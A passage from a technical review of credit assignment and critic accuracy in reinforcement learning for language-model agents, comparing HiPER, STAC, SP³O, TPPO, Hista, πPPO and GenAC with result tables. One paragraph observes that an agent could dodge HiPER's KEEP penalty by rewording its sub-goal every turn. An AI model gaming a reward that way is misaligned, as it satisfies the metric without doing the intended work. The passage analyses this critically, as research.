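The 0.80 after turn 2 comes from the planning head because turn 3 begins a new segment, so the final failure doesn't reduce the credit for the first two actions. The poor choice of sub-goal doesn't reduce it either, because their baseline of 0.30 already reflects that choice.

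The credit for sub-goals is less clean. The planning head predicts 0.5 at the start and 0.8 at the list, so at λ = 0 the first sub-goal gets +0.3 and the second gets −0.8. But the first was a poor choice, which lowered the value from 0.5 to 0.3, and the second was a good one, which raised it from 0.8 to 0.9. Both credits have the wrong sign because each includes the execution of the whole segment:

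$$\delta^{\text{high}}=\big[V^{\text{low}}(s,o)-V^{\text{high}}(s)\big]+\sum_t\delta_t^{\text{low}}$$

For the first segment, this is −0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 = +0.3. With exact values, the execution terms average zero over many attempts, and the average credits are the correct −0.2 and +0.1. HiPER could instead use the difference in brackets directly. That would remove the noise from execution but make a sub-goal's credit depend entirely on the critic.

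HiPER accepts that dependence for switching decisions. Suppose the execution head predicts 0.6 if the agent keeps searching the help pages at turn 3, and the policy switches with probability 0.4. SWITCH then gets (1 − 0.4) × (0.8 − 0.6) = +0.12, regardless of how the attempt ends.

### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

With Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER had the highest success rate on both ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop's shopping tasks. The scores are percentages, averaged over three training runs. GiGPO is a critic-free method that compares actions taken from matching states.

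| Method | ALFWorld, all tasks | ALFWorld, two-object tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 82.8 | 75.0 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 85.4 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 79.2 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 97.4 | 95.5 | 83.3 |

Peng and colleagues took GiGPO's scores, and the WebShop scores for PPO and GRPO, from the GiGPO paper. HiPER also learned faster on ALFWorld, passing 80 per cent after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO took about 140.

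In ALFWorld's two-object tasks, the agent must find one object and put it in place, then do the same with another. HiPER beat PPO by 20.5 percentage points on these tasks and by 14.6 across all ALFWorld tasks. We would expect this difference if better credit for subtasks were helping, but the largest gain was on tasks that involve cooling an object, where HiPER scored 100 per cent and PPO 52.5 per cent.

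Critic size made a large difference for the smaller policy. When Peng and colleagues paired a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 0.5-billion-parameter critic, ALFWorld success fell from 95.3 to 87.5 per cent, and success on two-object tasks fell from 91.3 to 39.3 per cent. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter critic lowered overall success by only 1.3 points. Chen and colleagues found that VETTA, their method with separate turn and token values, still performed strongly when its critic kept only the network's early layers, so a critic can need much less compute than the policy if it remains accurate enough.

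### How much comes from the advantage estimator?

The baselines above used ReAct, a prompt format in which the model reasons and then acts without a lasting sub-goal. Peng and colleagues therefore retrained them with HiPER's Plan-Execute format. The next table gives ALFWorld success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | ReAct format | Plan-Execute format |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
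| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | not tested | 95.3 |
| HiPER without the KEEP penalty | not tested | 76.6 |

The new format alone raised PPO by 13.1 points, almost half of the 27.1-point gap between ordinary PPO and HiPER. The other 14 points may reflect both the advantage estimator and HiPER's KEEP penalty, a small amount subtracted from the reward whenever the agent keeps its sub-goal. Peng and colleagues added the penalty to encourage the agent to try new sub-goals and to stop it from holding one for a whole attempt. HiPER scored above 90 per cent with any penalty from 0.1 to 0.5, but 76.6 per cent without one, which is below PPO with the same format.

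The paper describes the KEEP penalty as specific to HiPER, so PPO was presumably trained without it. Separating the effect of the estimator from that of the penalty would require training PPO with both the new format and the penalty. Without that comparison, the 14 points can only be attributed to the estimator and the penalty together.

The penalty also changes the objective. A success is worth 10, and the best-scoring penalty was 0.3 for each turn on which the agent kept its previous sub-goal, so an agent that finishes in 15 turns with a single sub-goal loses 14 × 0.3 = 4.2. It could avoid the loss by rewording its sub-goal every turn.

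Part of the penalty's benefit may come from how the code handles failure. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an attempt reaches the turn limit, HiPER's released ALFWorld code is set to use the planning head's own prediction for the start of the current segment instead of the next segment's value. If γ is close to 1, this prediction nearly cancels out, so the last sub-goal of a stuck attempt gets almost no blame and the planning head doesn't learn that the attempt failed. Penalizing every kept turn would restore some of that signal, though nobody has tested this explanation.

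### What the theorems cover

Peng and colleagues prove that HiPER's average update is correct when both heads are exact and λ = 1 at both levels. Otherwise, they attribute the remaining bias to bootstrapping and critic error, but they don't bound the size of either.

At λ = 1, a wrong critic does not bias ordinary GAE. HiPER keeps this property for sub-goals but loses it for actions, because the last action in a segment always bootstraps from the planning head. For example, if the agent's log-in segment ends in an old account with no invoices and the planning head predicts 0.6 instead of 0, every action in the segment gets 0.6 too much credit at λ = 1. A wrong critic can also bias the switching signal, since it consists only of predictions.

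Under the second theorem, which also assumes exact values and λ = 1, the advantage for actions has no more variance in HiPER than in flat GAE. The proof first uses the fact that HiPER's estimate stops at the segment boundary, which removes noise from later segments, and then the fact that its baseline depends on the active sub-goal. Flat GAE can also reduce noise from later segments by lowering λ, so that benefit isn't unique to a hierarchy. The theorem doesn't cover the advantages for sub-goals or switching. At λ = 1, the sub-goal advantage is the full return minus a baseline, so it still contains all the noise from later segments.

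### Sub-goals that last one turn

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues found that HiPER's agents often replaced their sub-goals almost immediately. They trained Qwen3-0.6B using the released code. By the end of training, the agent was dropping a sub-goal after a single turn on 55 per cent of turns in ALFWorld and 60 per cent in WebShop. The average ALFWorld segment lasted 1.7 turns, and at that length the planning level adds almost nothing. The opposite problem was rarer. On 15 per cent of turns in ALFWorld and 11 per cent in WebShop, the agent kept a sub-goal that had already lasted eight turns or more.

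The design of the switching signal is a likely explanation. The signal compares two predictions, but training corrects only one of them each turn, so the other is always an extrapolation. After KEEP, the execution head gets a target for the old sub-goal, but the planning head gets none. After SWITCH, the planning head gets a target, but the execution head gets none for the old sub-goal, because the outcome of continuing it is unknown. HiPER also divides the switching advantages by their standard deviation in each batch. When the two heads nearly agree, this scales up small differences that may be mostly critic error.

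Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues emphasise that the signal also doesn't account for how long the sub-goal has been active. Their remedy, STAC, subtracts 0.1 from the normalised switching advantage when the agent replaces a sub-goal after one turn or keeps one that has lasted at least eight turns. The eight-turn threshold comes from dividing the 50-turn limit by the average number of phases in a solved task, which gives 8.9 for ALFWorld. STAC doesn't change the reward, the critic's targets or the other two advantages, so its penalties, unlike HiPER's KEEP penalty, can't affect the credit for earlier decisions.

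| Model and benchmark | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 83.3 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop | 61.4 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ALFWorld | 28.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 1.8 | 17.6 |

These are success rates in per cent at each run's best checkpoint, averaged over three runs. In ALFWorld with Qwen3-0.6B, one-turn replacements fell from 55 to 7 per cent of turns, and the average segment grew to four turns. Success on two-object tasks rose from 23.1 to 81.1 per cent, but HiPER's three runs on these tasks had a standard deviation of 31 points. The penalty on early switching accounted for most of the gain. ALFWorld success was 89.2 per cent with that penalty alone and 84.1 per cent with only the penalty on stale sub-goals, which is close to HiPER's 83.3.

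Peng and colleagues penalize the agent for keeping a sub-goal, whereas STAC mainly penalizes it for switching too soon. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues set the KEEP penalty to zero in the runs above, so they did not compare STAC with HiPER as its designers tuned it. They also ran both methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where STAC finished 4.7 points ahead. Their HiPER runs on that model ended at 85.2 per cent, about ten points below the published 95.3. Differences in how the papers select checkpoints may explain part of that gap.

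In theory, switching subtasks often need not hurt performance. Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can do better than planned by interrupting an option when a better one becomes available. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) proves a related result for two-level hierarchies outside language models. If the rule for choosing subtasks is optimal for an agent that must finish each one, letting the agent apply that rule at every step never lowers its expected return. In the paper's grid example, where each step gives a reward of −1, the agent needs 12 steps on average when it finishes every subtask, 11 when it applies the same rule at every step, and 8 when it is trained to choose at every step.

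A small language model meets few of these conditions. Its choices are far from optimal. HiPER's prompt includes only the most recent observations, so the sub-goal text also serves as a memory of what the agent was doing. Liu and Jing recommend collecting training data with subtasks that run to completion, because persistence helps exploration, and letting the agent choose a subtask at every step only after training. Neither HiPER nor STAC has been tested that way.

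## How well do learned critics track value within a long response?

Standard critics learn which responses are likely to succeed but are poor at tracking how the chance of success changes within a response. In tests from 2026, mostly on maths problems, PPO's critics gave nearly the same prediction throughout a response, even where the true value rose or fell sharply. In one study, the critics got the direction of a change right about as often as a coin flip would. New ways of training the critic reduced these errors somewhat and produced much better policies, but the critic's accuracy seems to have improved too little to explain how much better the policies became.

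### Three abilities to test

All these tests extend the check that Kazemnejad and colleagues ran in 2024, which compared a critic's predictions with Monte Carlo values. The comparison can test three abilities:

- telling good responses from bad ones
- ranking the points within one response by value
- getting the direction of a local change right.

A critic can separate successful attempts from failed ones without ranking the points within an attempt or tracking whether value rises or falls between them. If it predicts 0.9 throughout an attempt that succeeds and 0.1 throughout one that fails, it separates the two perfectly but shows no change within either. A critic can also rank most points correctly and still get the direction of a change wrong. Suppose the true values at four successive points are 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. A critic whose predictions climb steadily ranks five of the six pairs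 of points correctly but misses the only fall, from 0.6 to 0.5.

Credit for a subtask is the difference between two values in the same response, so it depends on the last two abilities. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, separate the errors that matter for it from those that don't. For a response with $m$ test points, predictions $v_t$ and true values $q_t$,

$$\frac1m\sum_t (v_t-q_t)^2=(\bar v-\bar q)^2+\frac1m\sum_t\big[(v_t-\bar v)-(q_t-\bar q)\big]^2$$

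where a bar marks the average over the response. The first term is the error in the overall level, which cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another. The second is the error in the shape, and it goes straight into the credit for subtasks.

Measuring the change in value between two points takes more continuations than measuring the value at a single point. When both values are near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.16 with 20 continuations from each point and 0.06 with 128.

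### Critics that predict the group average

The State Value Estimation Benchmark measures how far value estimates are from Monte Carlo values at points inside a response. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built it from maths, science, general and programming questions with a success rate between 10 and 80 per cent. They picked several points in each attempt and ran 20 continuations from each to calculate the Monte Carlo values. The score is the mean absolute error, so lower is better.

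In one test of PPO's critic on its own, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was frozen and the critic was trained on attempts the policy had already made. The test covered about 1,000 maths problems and 5,000 points within responses. On problems that were new to the critic, its error was 0.161 with λ = 1 and 0.169 with λ = 0.95. GRPO's group average, taken over 40 attempts, had an error of 0.164, although it gives every point in a response the same value. Even when the critic was trained on the test problems themselves, its error only fell to 0.152 with λ = 1. The critic's predictions clustered tightly around the group average.

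Some of this error is noise in the benchmark, which estimates its reference values from only 20 continuations. With a larger policy on the same kind of problem, a single fresh continuation had an error of 0.223. This implies that even a perfect critic would have an error of up to about 0.08. In that test, the group average had an error of 0.175 and PPO's critic had an error of 0.159, so the critic closed less than a fifth of the gap between the group average and a perfect critic.

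### How a flat critic assigns credit

For the successful four-segment attempt from the section on units of credit, a flat critic predicts 0.5 at every point, while a nearly flat one predicts 0.50, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.51, which preserves a tenth of the true variation.

| Segment | True change in value | Local credit, exact critic | Flat critic | Nearly flat critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.7 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.02 |
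| 2 | 0.7 → 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.2 → 0.6 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 0.6 → success | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.49 |

With the flat critic, local credit gives the whole reward to the last segment, and the mistake in segment 2 is not penalized. At λ = 1, the same critic gives +0.5 to every segment, which is whole-trajectory credit. Intermediate values of λ give each segment credit that depends only on its distance from the end.

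The nearly flat critic gets every direction right, but segment 4 receives about ten times as much credit as any other. An error of 0.05 at a single boundary could cancel or reverse some of the smaller credits.

### Estimating value from similar attempts

Chen and colleagues propose two replacements for the critic that compare partial attempts at the same problem. One of them, Numca, is designed for maths and uses the numbers in a solution as milestones. It describes each point in a solution by the set of numbers that have appeared so far, and estimates that point's value as the average reward of all attempts that reached the same set.

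That average includes the attempt's own reward. Late in a solution, there may be no other attempt with exactly the same numbers, in which case the estimate is the attempt's own outcome. If training subtracts this estimate as a baseline, the advantage there is zero.

Hista compares the language model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes as it reads the text. For each point in a response, Hista finds the most similar points among attempts at the same problem and averages their final rewards, giving closer matches more weight. This requires no extra attempts or trained critic. The table gives errors for a policy with 3 billion parameters. In this comparison, PPO's critic had trained on the test problems.

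| Estimate | Maths with many numbers | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO's critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Two fresh continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |

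Numca does best on the problems it was designed for and is close to the group average on science and general questions. Hista is more accurate than PPO's critic in every column and about as accurate as sampling two fresh continuations from each point.

The effect on training was modest. Numca raised the average score of a small maths model by just over one point compared with GRPO. Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, for nine base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Average scores changed by between −0.4 and +2.3 points. Adding Hista to GSPO, which optimises each response as a whole, lowered the average by 0.2 points.

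### Value flattening

A mean absolute error doesn't show whether a critic misses sharp changes in value or is slightly wrong everywhere. Li and colleagues looked at the changes directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on maths problems and compared its critic's predictions with Monte Carlo estimates at 19 points in each of 64 responses, using 128 to 256 continuations from each point. The Monte Carlo estimates often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions barely changed. Li and colleagues call this value flattening.

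As training went on, the critic's average prediction for a response became better at separating successes from failures, which is the first of the three abilities. But its predictions varied less within each response, and the other two abilities require that variation.

Li and colleagues also reproduced the effect in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into a hole. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the value of a square is the chance of reaching the goal from it. This lets researchers compare the critic's estimates with the true values across the whole grid. With the training settings fixed, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

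This shows that flattening isn't specific to language. But a larger grid has more squares, so with the same settings each one presumably received fewer visits. Too little data per state could therefore also explain the result.

### Does the loss favour flat predictions?

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the critic's loss. With λ = 1 and a terminal reward, every point in a response has the same target, the final reward $R$. Write each error as

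$$v_t-R=(v_t-\bar v)+(\bar v-R)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the $T$ tokens gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The cross term drops out because the deviations from the average sum to zero. The first term on the right measures how far the average prediction is from the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss seems to penalise the critic for any change in its prediction.

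However, this loss is lowest when the predictions are exactly right. Suppose every response starts with a value of 0.5, which changes halfway through to either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The table gives the average loss over many responses, with one prediction at the start of each and one halfway through.

| Critic | Error of the average prediction | Variance within the response | Total loss |
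|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 0.5 at both points | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| Exact: 0.5, then 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.1825 | 0.0225 | 0.2050 |

The exact critic pays a variance penalty of 0.0225, but its average prediction moves towards the outcome, which saves 0.0675. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, include the general proof. At a state with true value $V$, the expected loss for a prediction $v$ is

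$$(v-V)^2+V(1-V)$$

and only the first term depends on the critic. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the penalty therefore does not flatten anything. It can only act through limited data or through the way the critic trains.

Limited data could easily make a critic's predictions flat within each response. The critic sees most long responses only once or a few times, each with a single outcome. If it memorised those outcomes, it would predict 1 throughout every successful response and 0 throughout every failed one, and its training loss would be zero, lower than that of the exact critic. A critic that had learned only how hard each problem is would also make flat predictions, because the difficulty is the same at every point in a response. Learning how value changes within a response is harder, because the critic has to learn from many different responses which steps tend to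 come before success.

Li and colleagues propose redundancy as the second cause. Neighbouring states differ by one token, and the team found that the critic's gradients at nearby positions are very similar. Similar gradients alone don't explain flattening, because the loss is an average over tokens, so a hundred copies of the same gradient have the same effect as one.

### Training the critic on three points

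Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O, applies the critic's loss at only three points in a response, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through, with a fourth at 95 per cent if the response has at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and the policy's update rule doesn't change.

SP³O reduced the squared error in the shape of the critic's predictions, relative to PPO, by 36 per cent at the first point, 11 per cent at the second and 21 per cent at the third. Its critic was trained on these points, so the figures are weak evidence of its accuracy between them. Each critic was also compared with the values of its own policy, and some policies may be easier to predict than others.

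The average score on seven maths benchmarks rose as follows, in per cent:

| Model | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |

The method clearly helped the smaller model, but the paper's ablations cast doubt on its explanation. Training on three random points scored 36.6 per cent, slightly below ordinary PPO, even though random points are just as sparse and usually far apart. Using 16 fixed points instead of three or eight also removed most of the benefit, yet 16 evenly spaced points in an 8,000-token response are about 500 tokens apart, so their states should not be near-duplicates.

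The variance term remains even with fewer points, because the loss splits the same way for any set of points. If predictions rise steadily from 0 to 1, their variance is 0.083 over the whole response and 0.060 over the three chosen points.

Training the critic at fixed percentages of a response's length also changes what it learns. A point 900 tokens into a response lies at 30, 60 or 90 per cent only if the full response is 3,000, 1,500 or 1,000 tokens long. At that point, the critic is therefore trained to predict the success rate of attempts with roughly those lengths. This may differ from the success rate of all attempts that pass through the point, and even unlimited data would not remove the bias.

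The position of the last point mattered. Without the extra point at 95 per cent, the score fell from 45.6 to 44.1 per cent, and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1.1 to 18.3 per cent. SP³O may help mainly by leaving out the early part of the response, where the final outcome is a particularly noisy target, but the ablations do not test this.

### The direction of a change

Wang and colleagues measured the third ability at five checkpoints while training Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO. For each checkpoint, they used 512 responses and estimated the Monte Carlo value at nine points in each response, with 128 continuations per point. They then checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo value between neighbouring points. The critic got the direction right 50.3 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 per cent at the last.

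In one response, the policy wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. The Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992, nearly the largest fall possible, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

The test excludes intervals in which the Monte Carlo value did not change. About 2,000 intervals remained at the last checkpoint, so 45.9 per cent is probably a little worse than chance. A critic could score below half without making systematic errors about the text. If its predictions always rose, it would be right exactly as often as the true value rises, which could be less than half the time.

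Their method, Tracking-Value PPO or TPPO, makes the critic predict changes. It relies on a form of Bayes' rule. If an action takes the value from $V$ to $V'$, then

$$\log\frac{V'}{1-V'}=\log\frac{V}{1-V}+\log\frac{\Pr(\text{action}\mid\text{success})}{\Pr(\text{action}\mid\text{failure})}$$

The log-odds of success are $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$. In the example above, segment 2 lowered the value from 0.7 to 0.2, which divides the odds of success by about nine. The segment's text is therefore about nine times as likely in attempts that fail as in attempts that succeed.

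TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far to get the log-odds, and converts the log-odds into a probability. Training needs no labels for individual steps because it compares this probability with the final outcome, using cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions.

The sum does not force the critic to get the changes right, because any sequence of values, including a flat one, can be written this way. What differs is how the critic learns. The gradient for the number at token $i$ is

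$$\frac1T\sum_{t\ge i}(\hat V_t-R)$$

so each number gets feedback from every later prediction that depends on it.

To separate the critic from the rest of training, Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained three critics on it. The table gives the percentage of changes whose direction each critic got right. The last column includes only changes larger than one standard error.

| Critic | All changes | Clearer changes |
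|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.7 | 51.1 |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7 | 53.9 |

TPPO scores two to three points higher than the standard critic with the same loss, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap slightly. Noise in the Monte Carlo values lowers all of these scores, because a change that is pure noise still exceeds one standard error about a third of the time, and no critic could predict its direction. Even so, a critic that is right 54 per cent of the time helps very little in deciding which subtask deserves credit.

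### Large gains from a small improvement

TPPO's benchmark results are much more impressive. Compared with PPO, it raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks from 34.6 to 41.6 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter base model and from 37.5 to 45.9 per cent for the 8-billion one. On a set of coding tests with Qwen3.5-9B, the average gain was 7 points. A two-point improvement in direction seems unlikely to explain these gains, especially since the main experiments use λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline and its errors don't bias the average update.

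Part of the explanation may be that the frozen-policy test understates the difference between PPO's critic and TPPO's. When critic and policy trained together, PPO's critic got worse while TPPO's didn't, and the gap in direction accuracy grew to 4–7 points.

Wang and colleagues also compared the sign of each advantage with that of a reference advantage, which uses the Monte Carlo value instead of the critic's. At the last four checkpoints, TPPO's signs agreed with the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's.

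Most of that gain probably comes from how the measure handles ties. As Kumar and colleagues pointed out, credit at λ = 1 can't change sign within an attempt, because with predictions between 0 and 1 it is positive after a success and negative after a failure. The reference advantage almost always has the same sign. The exception is when all 128 continuations end the same way as the original attempt, which makes the reference advantage exactly zero. The measure then counts any other prediction as a disagreement.

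If this is right, TPPO should gain most where its policy's attempts less often reached points at which the outcome was already settled. The share of intervals in which the Monte Carlo value changed roughly indicates how often the outcome was still open.

| Training step | Value changed, PPO (%) | Value changed, TPPO (%) | Difference (points) | TPPO's gain in sign agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
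| 100 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 58.7 | 72.5 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 53.4 | 68.2 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 47.5 | 67.3 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 48.6 | 67.6 | 19.0 | 19.4 |

The last two columns nearly match at every step, so the gain in sign agreement reflects differences between the two policies more than differences between the two critics.

PPO's policy increasingly produced attempts whose outcome was settled early. Wang and colleagues also found that TPPO's policy kept more variety in its outputs and had smaller gradients. The critics may explain this difference. Once an outcome is settled, later choices don't matter, so their true advantages are zero. If a flat critic still predicts 0.5 at that point, every remaining token of a successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.5. The resulting updates cancel on average, but in any one batch they reinforce whatever text the policy happened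 to produce, which could reduce its variety. A critic can avoid this by correctly predicting near-certain success or failure, even if it doesn't identify the step that decided the outcome. On a set of competition problems, TPPO's predictions had a lower absolute error than PPO's at every position tested. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

The loss function also mattered. A standard critic trained with cross-entropy did better than ordinary PPO, though not as well as TPPO. When Wang and colleagues trained TPPO's critic with squared error instead, performance deteriorated early and stayed well below the other versions. The log-odds from TPPO's critic at the first token averaged −0.03 and hardly varied, so the critic began almost every response with a prediction of about 0.49, whether the problem was easy or hard. This suggests that TPPO's gains don't come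 from calibration at the start of a response.

Finally, the PPO runs used for comparison may have been weak. Li and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with PPO, and it scored 48.5 per cent on the same seven benchmarks, higher than TPPO's 45.9. The two groups' scores for the untrained model were within half a point, so their evaluations were probably similar. The two groups used different training problems, and other settings may also have differed. Still, the 11-point gap between the two PPO runs is larger than TPPO's gain. Running TPPO in the set-up where ordinary PPO does best would give a fairer estimate of what the new critic adds.

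### Scoring signals for agents

The experiments above mostly concern single responses to questions. In *QVal*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues (2026) test intermediate scores for agents that take many actions, without training a policy. They argue that benchmark results after training depend on many other engineering choices as well as the quality of the score, as TPPO's results illustrate.

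QVal tests whether a method's scores rank the possible actions in a state in the same order as their Q-values, the expected returns $Q(s,a)$ under a strong reference policy. The first version covers 21 methods from seven families in four environments, using six open-weight models. Some of the methods base their scores on a model's confidence, the similarity of embeddings (numerical representations of text or images), or self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

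Simple baselines that prompt a language model for a score consistently beat more elaborate methods from recent papers. Methods from the same family tended to perform alike, so the choice of family mattered more than the details. These results held across model sizes, environments and types of observation. *SignalBench*, which appears to be another version of the same study, adds that the findings also held across the types of signal estimated.

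This makes prompting a sensible first step for a designer who wants to reward subtasks, but a good ranking doesn't guarantee usable credit. If two actions have Q-values of 0.6 and 0.2, scores of 0.51 and 0.50 put them in the right order but shrink the difference from 0.4 to 0.01. A flattened critic could therefore do well on a ranking test. The Q-values also assume that the reference policy takes the later actions, and the policy in training may be much weaker. In the invoice task, a strong agent might do best by going straight to an advanced search form that a weaker agent can't fill in. A score that matches the strong agent's Q-values would then be high for an action after which the weaker agent usually fails.

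## Do critics improve when they see more information or reason before scoring?

Critics are more accurate when they see more information or reason before scoring, at least in mathematics. Late in a response, a critic that also read other attempts at the same problem had about a third of the squared error of PPO's critic. A critic that wrote out its reasoning before giving a value was more accurate than ordinary critics at every size tested. The policy improved more in the experiment with extra attempts, but the two experiments differ too much to compare directly, and neither involved an agent with subtasks.

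### Two possible causes of weak critics

Suppose the third line of a maths solution contains an algebra mistake. To predict the chance of success from there, a critic must detect the mistake and estimate how likely the policy is to correct it. An ordinary critic is given only the problem and the partial solution, and must make its prediction in one forward pass, a single run of the text through the network's layers.

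The critic may lack information because it has nothing to check the solution against. If so, seeing worked attempts at the same problem should help even a small critic. Alternatively, the task may need more computation than one pass allows. In that case, making the critic larger should help little, but letting it write intermediate steps should help much more.

### Showing the critic other attempts

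Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, tried adding information. In their method, πPPO, the policy makes eight attempts at each problem and a checker labels each one correct or incorrect. When the critic evaluates one attempt, it also reads two of the other seven, with their labels:

- one correct and one incorrect attempt, if the seven include both
- two correct attempts, if all seven succeeded
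- two incorrect attempts and the true answer, if all seven failed.

The paper's example problem is to find |x − y| given x + y = 25 and xy = 126. The correct reference attempt uses (x − y)² = (x + y)² − 4xy, while the incorrect one subtracts only 2xy. A critic given both can compare a new partial solution with each. The policy trains on all eight attempts anyway, so the references need no extra generation, but they make the critic's input much longer.

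Liang and colleagues call this critic self-privileged because it uses information from the policy's own attempts that the policy never receives. They discard the critic after training, so the policy doesn't come to depend on the references.

The references don't bias the average update either, because the critic's prediction, like an ordinary baseline, doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses next. This requires the references to exclude the attempt being evaluated, since otherwise the baseline would depend on the tokens it was helping to score. It also requires setting λ to 1, as Liang and colleagues did, so that the critic is only a baseline.

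Nor do the references change the value that the critic should predict. Write $I$ for the references and $R$ for the outcome. For a fixed policy, separate attempts at a problem are independent, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,I]=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]$$

Liang and colleagues argue that references can reduce the uncertainty that the partial solution leaves about the outcome. Their inequality allows for a reduction, but here it is zero, so the references would not improve the predictions of a perfect critic with full knowledge of the policy. References help a real critic by giving it information it would otherwise have to infer, such as how to solve the problem and where the current policy tends to go wrong.

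### What the references improve

To test the critics, Liang and colleagues ran 256 continuations from each of seven points in responses to 128 problems. At the last point, the mean squared error was about 0.05 for the new critic and 0.15 for PPO's critic. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. The error of PPO's critic generally grew over the course of a response. Late in a response, the new critic ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for PPO's critic.

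It improved less at tracking local changes. For the two types of reasoning step that make up about 90 per cent of all steps, its predicted changes in value had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual changes, compared with near zero for PPO's critic. At that correlation, the predictions account for only about 4 per cent of the variance in the actual changes.

The critic can predict the outcome in simpler ways than by judging the reasoning. Near the end of a response, it can compare the answer with a labelled one. It can also infer how the other attempts went from the choice of references, because two correct references mean that all seven succeeded. If the policy solves a problem 90 per cent of the time, this happens in about 48 per cent of cases, and the critic can then predict a high value without checking any steps. However, the choice of references can't explain the improvement on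 local changes, because the references stay the same throughout a response.

The policy's average scores on five sets of competition problems were as follows, in per cent:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| DAPO | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| πPPO | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| πPPO with a much smaller critic | 47.8 | 49.9 |
| πPPO, true answer only | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| πPPO, references without labels | 44.1 | 48.8 |
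| πPPO, two references with the same outcome | 43.6 | 48.6 |

The smaller critics, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, predicted outcomes better than PPO's full-size critics and produced better policies. This is strong evidence that critic size was not the main limit.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gains to the contrast between a correct and an incorrect attempt, because the version with two references that had the same outcome did little better than PPO. But that version also removes the clue about how many of the other attempts succeeded, since two correct references no longer mean that all seven did. Giving the critic only the success rate of the other attempts would show how much the clue matters. The gains hardly carried over to general science and knowledge questions, where πPPO averaged 64.7 per cent and GRPO 65.0 per cent with the larger model.

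### Letting the critic reason first

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that critics that score in a single pass are too limited. It draws on earlier work that constructed decision problems whose optimal values are P-complete to compute, meaning as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. A standard transformer applies a fixed number of layers per pass. Under common assumptions about numerical precision, this restricts what it can compute in one pass to the class TC⁰, which most theorists believe is smaller than P. If they are right, no single-pass transformer critic can represent all these value functions, but a transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can.

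The argument is about worst cases and exact answers, so it doesn't show that typical maths solutions are too hard to score in one pass. It is also about optimal values, whereas a critic predicts whether the current policy will succeed.

Shan and colleagues froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size. Ordinary critics had similar errors at every size, and their accuracy varied widely between runs. Critics that reasoned before scoring had lower errors at every size, became more accurate as they grew, and varied less between runs.

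The GenAC method splits a response into segments of about 120 tokens. For each segment, the critic reads the problem and the solution so far, writes about 300 tokens of reasoning, and ends with an integer from 0 to 10, which the code divides by 10. The critic's prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward.

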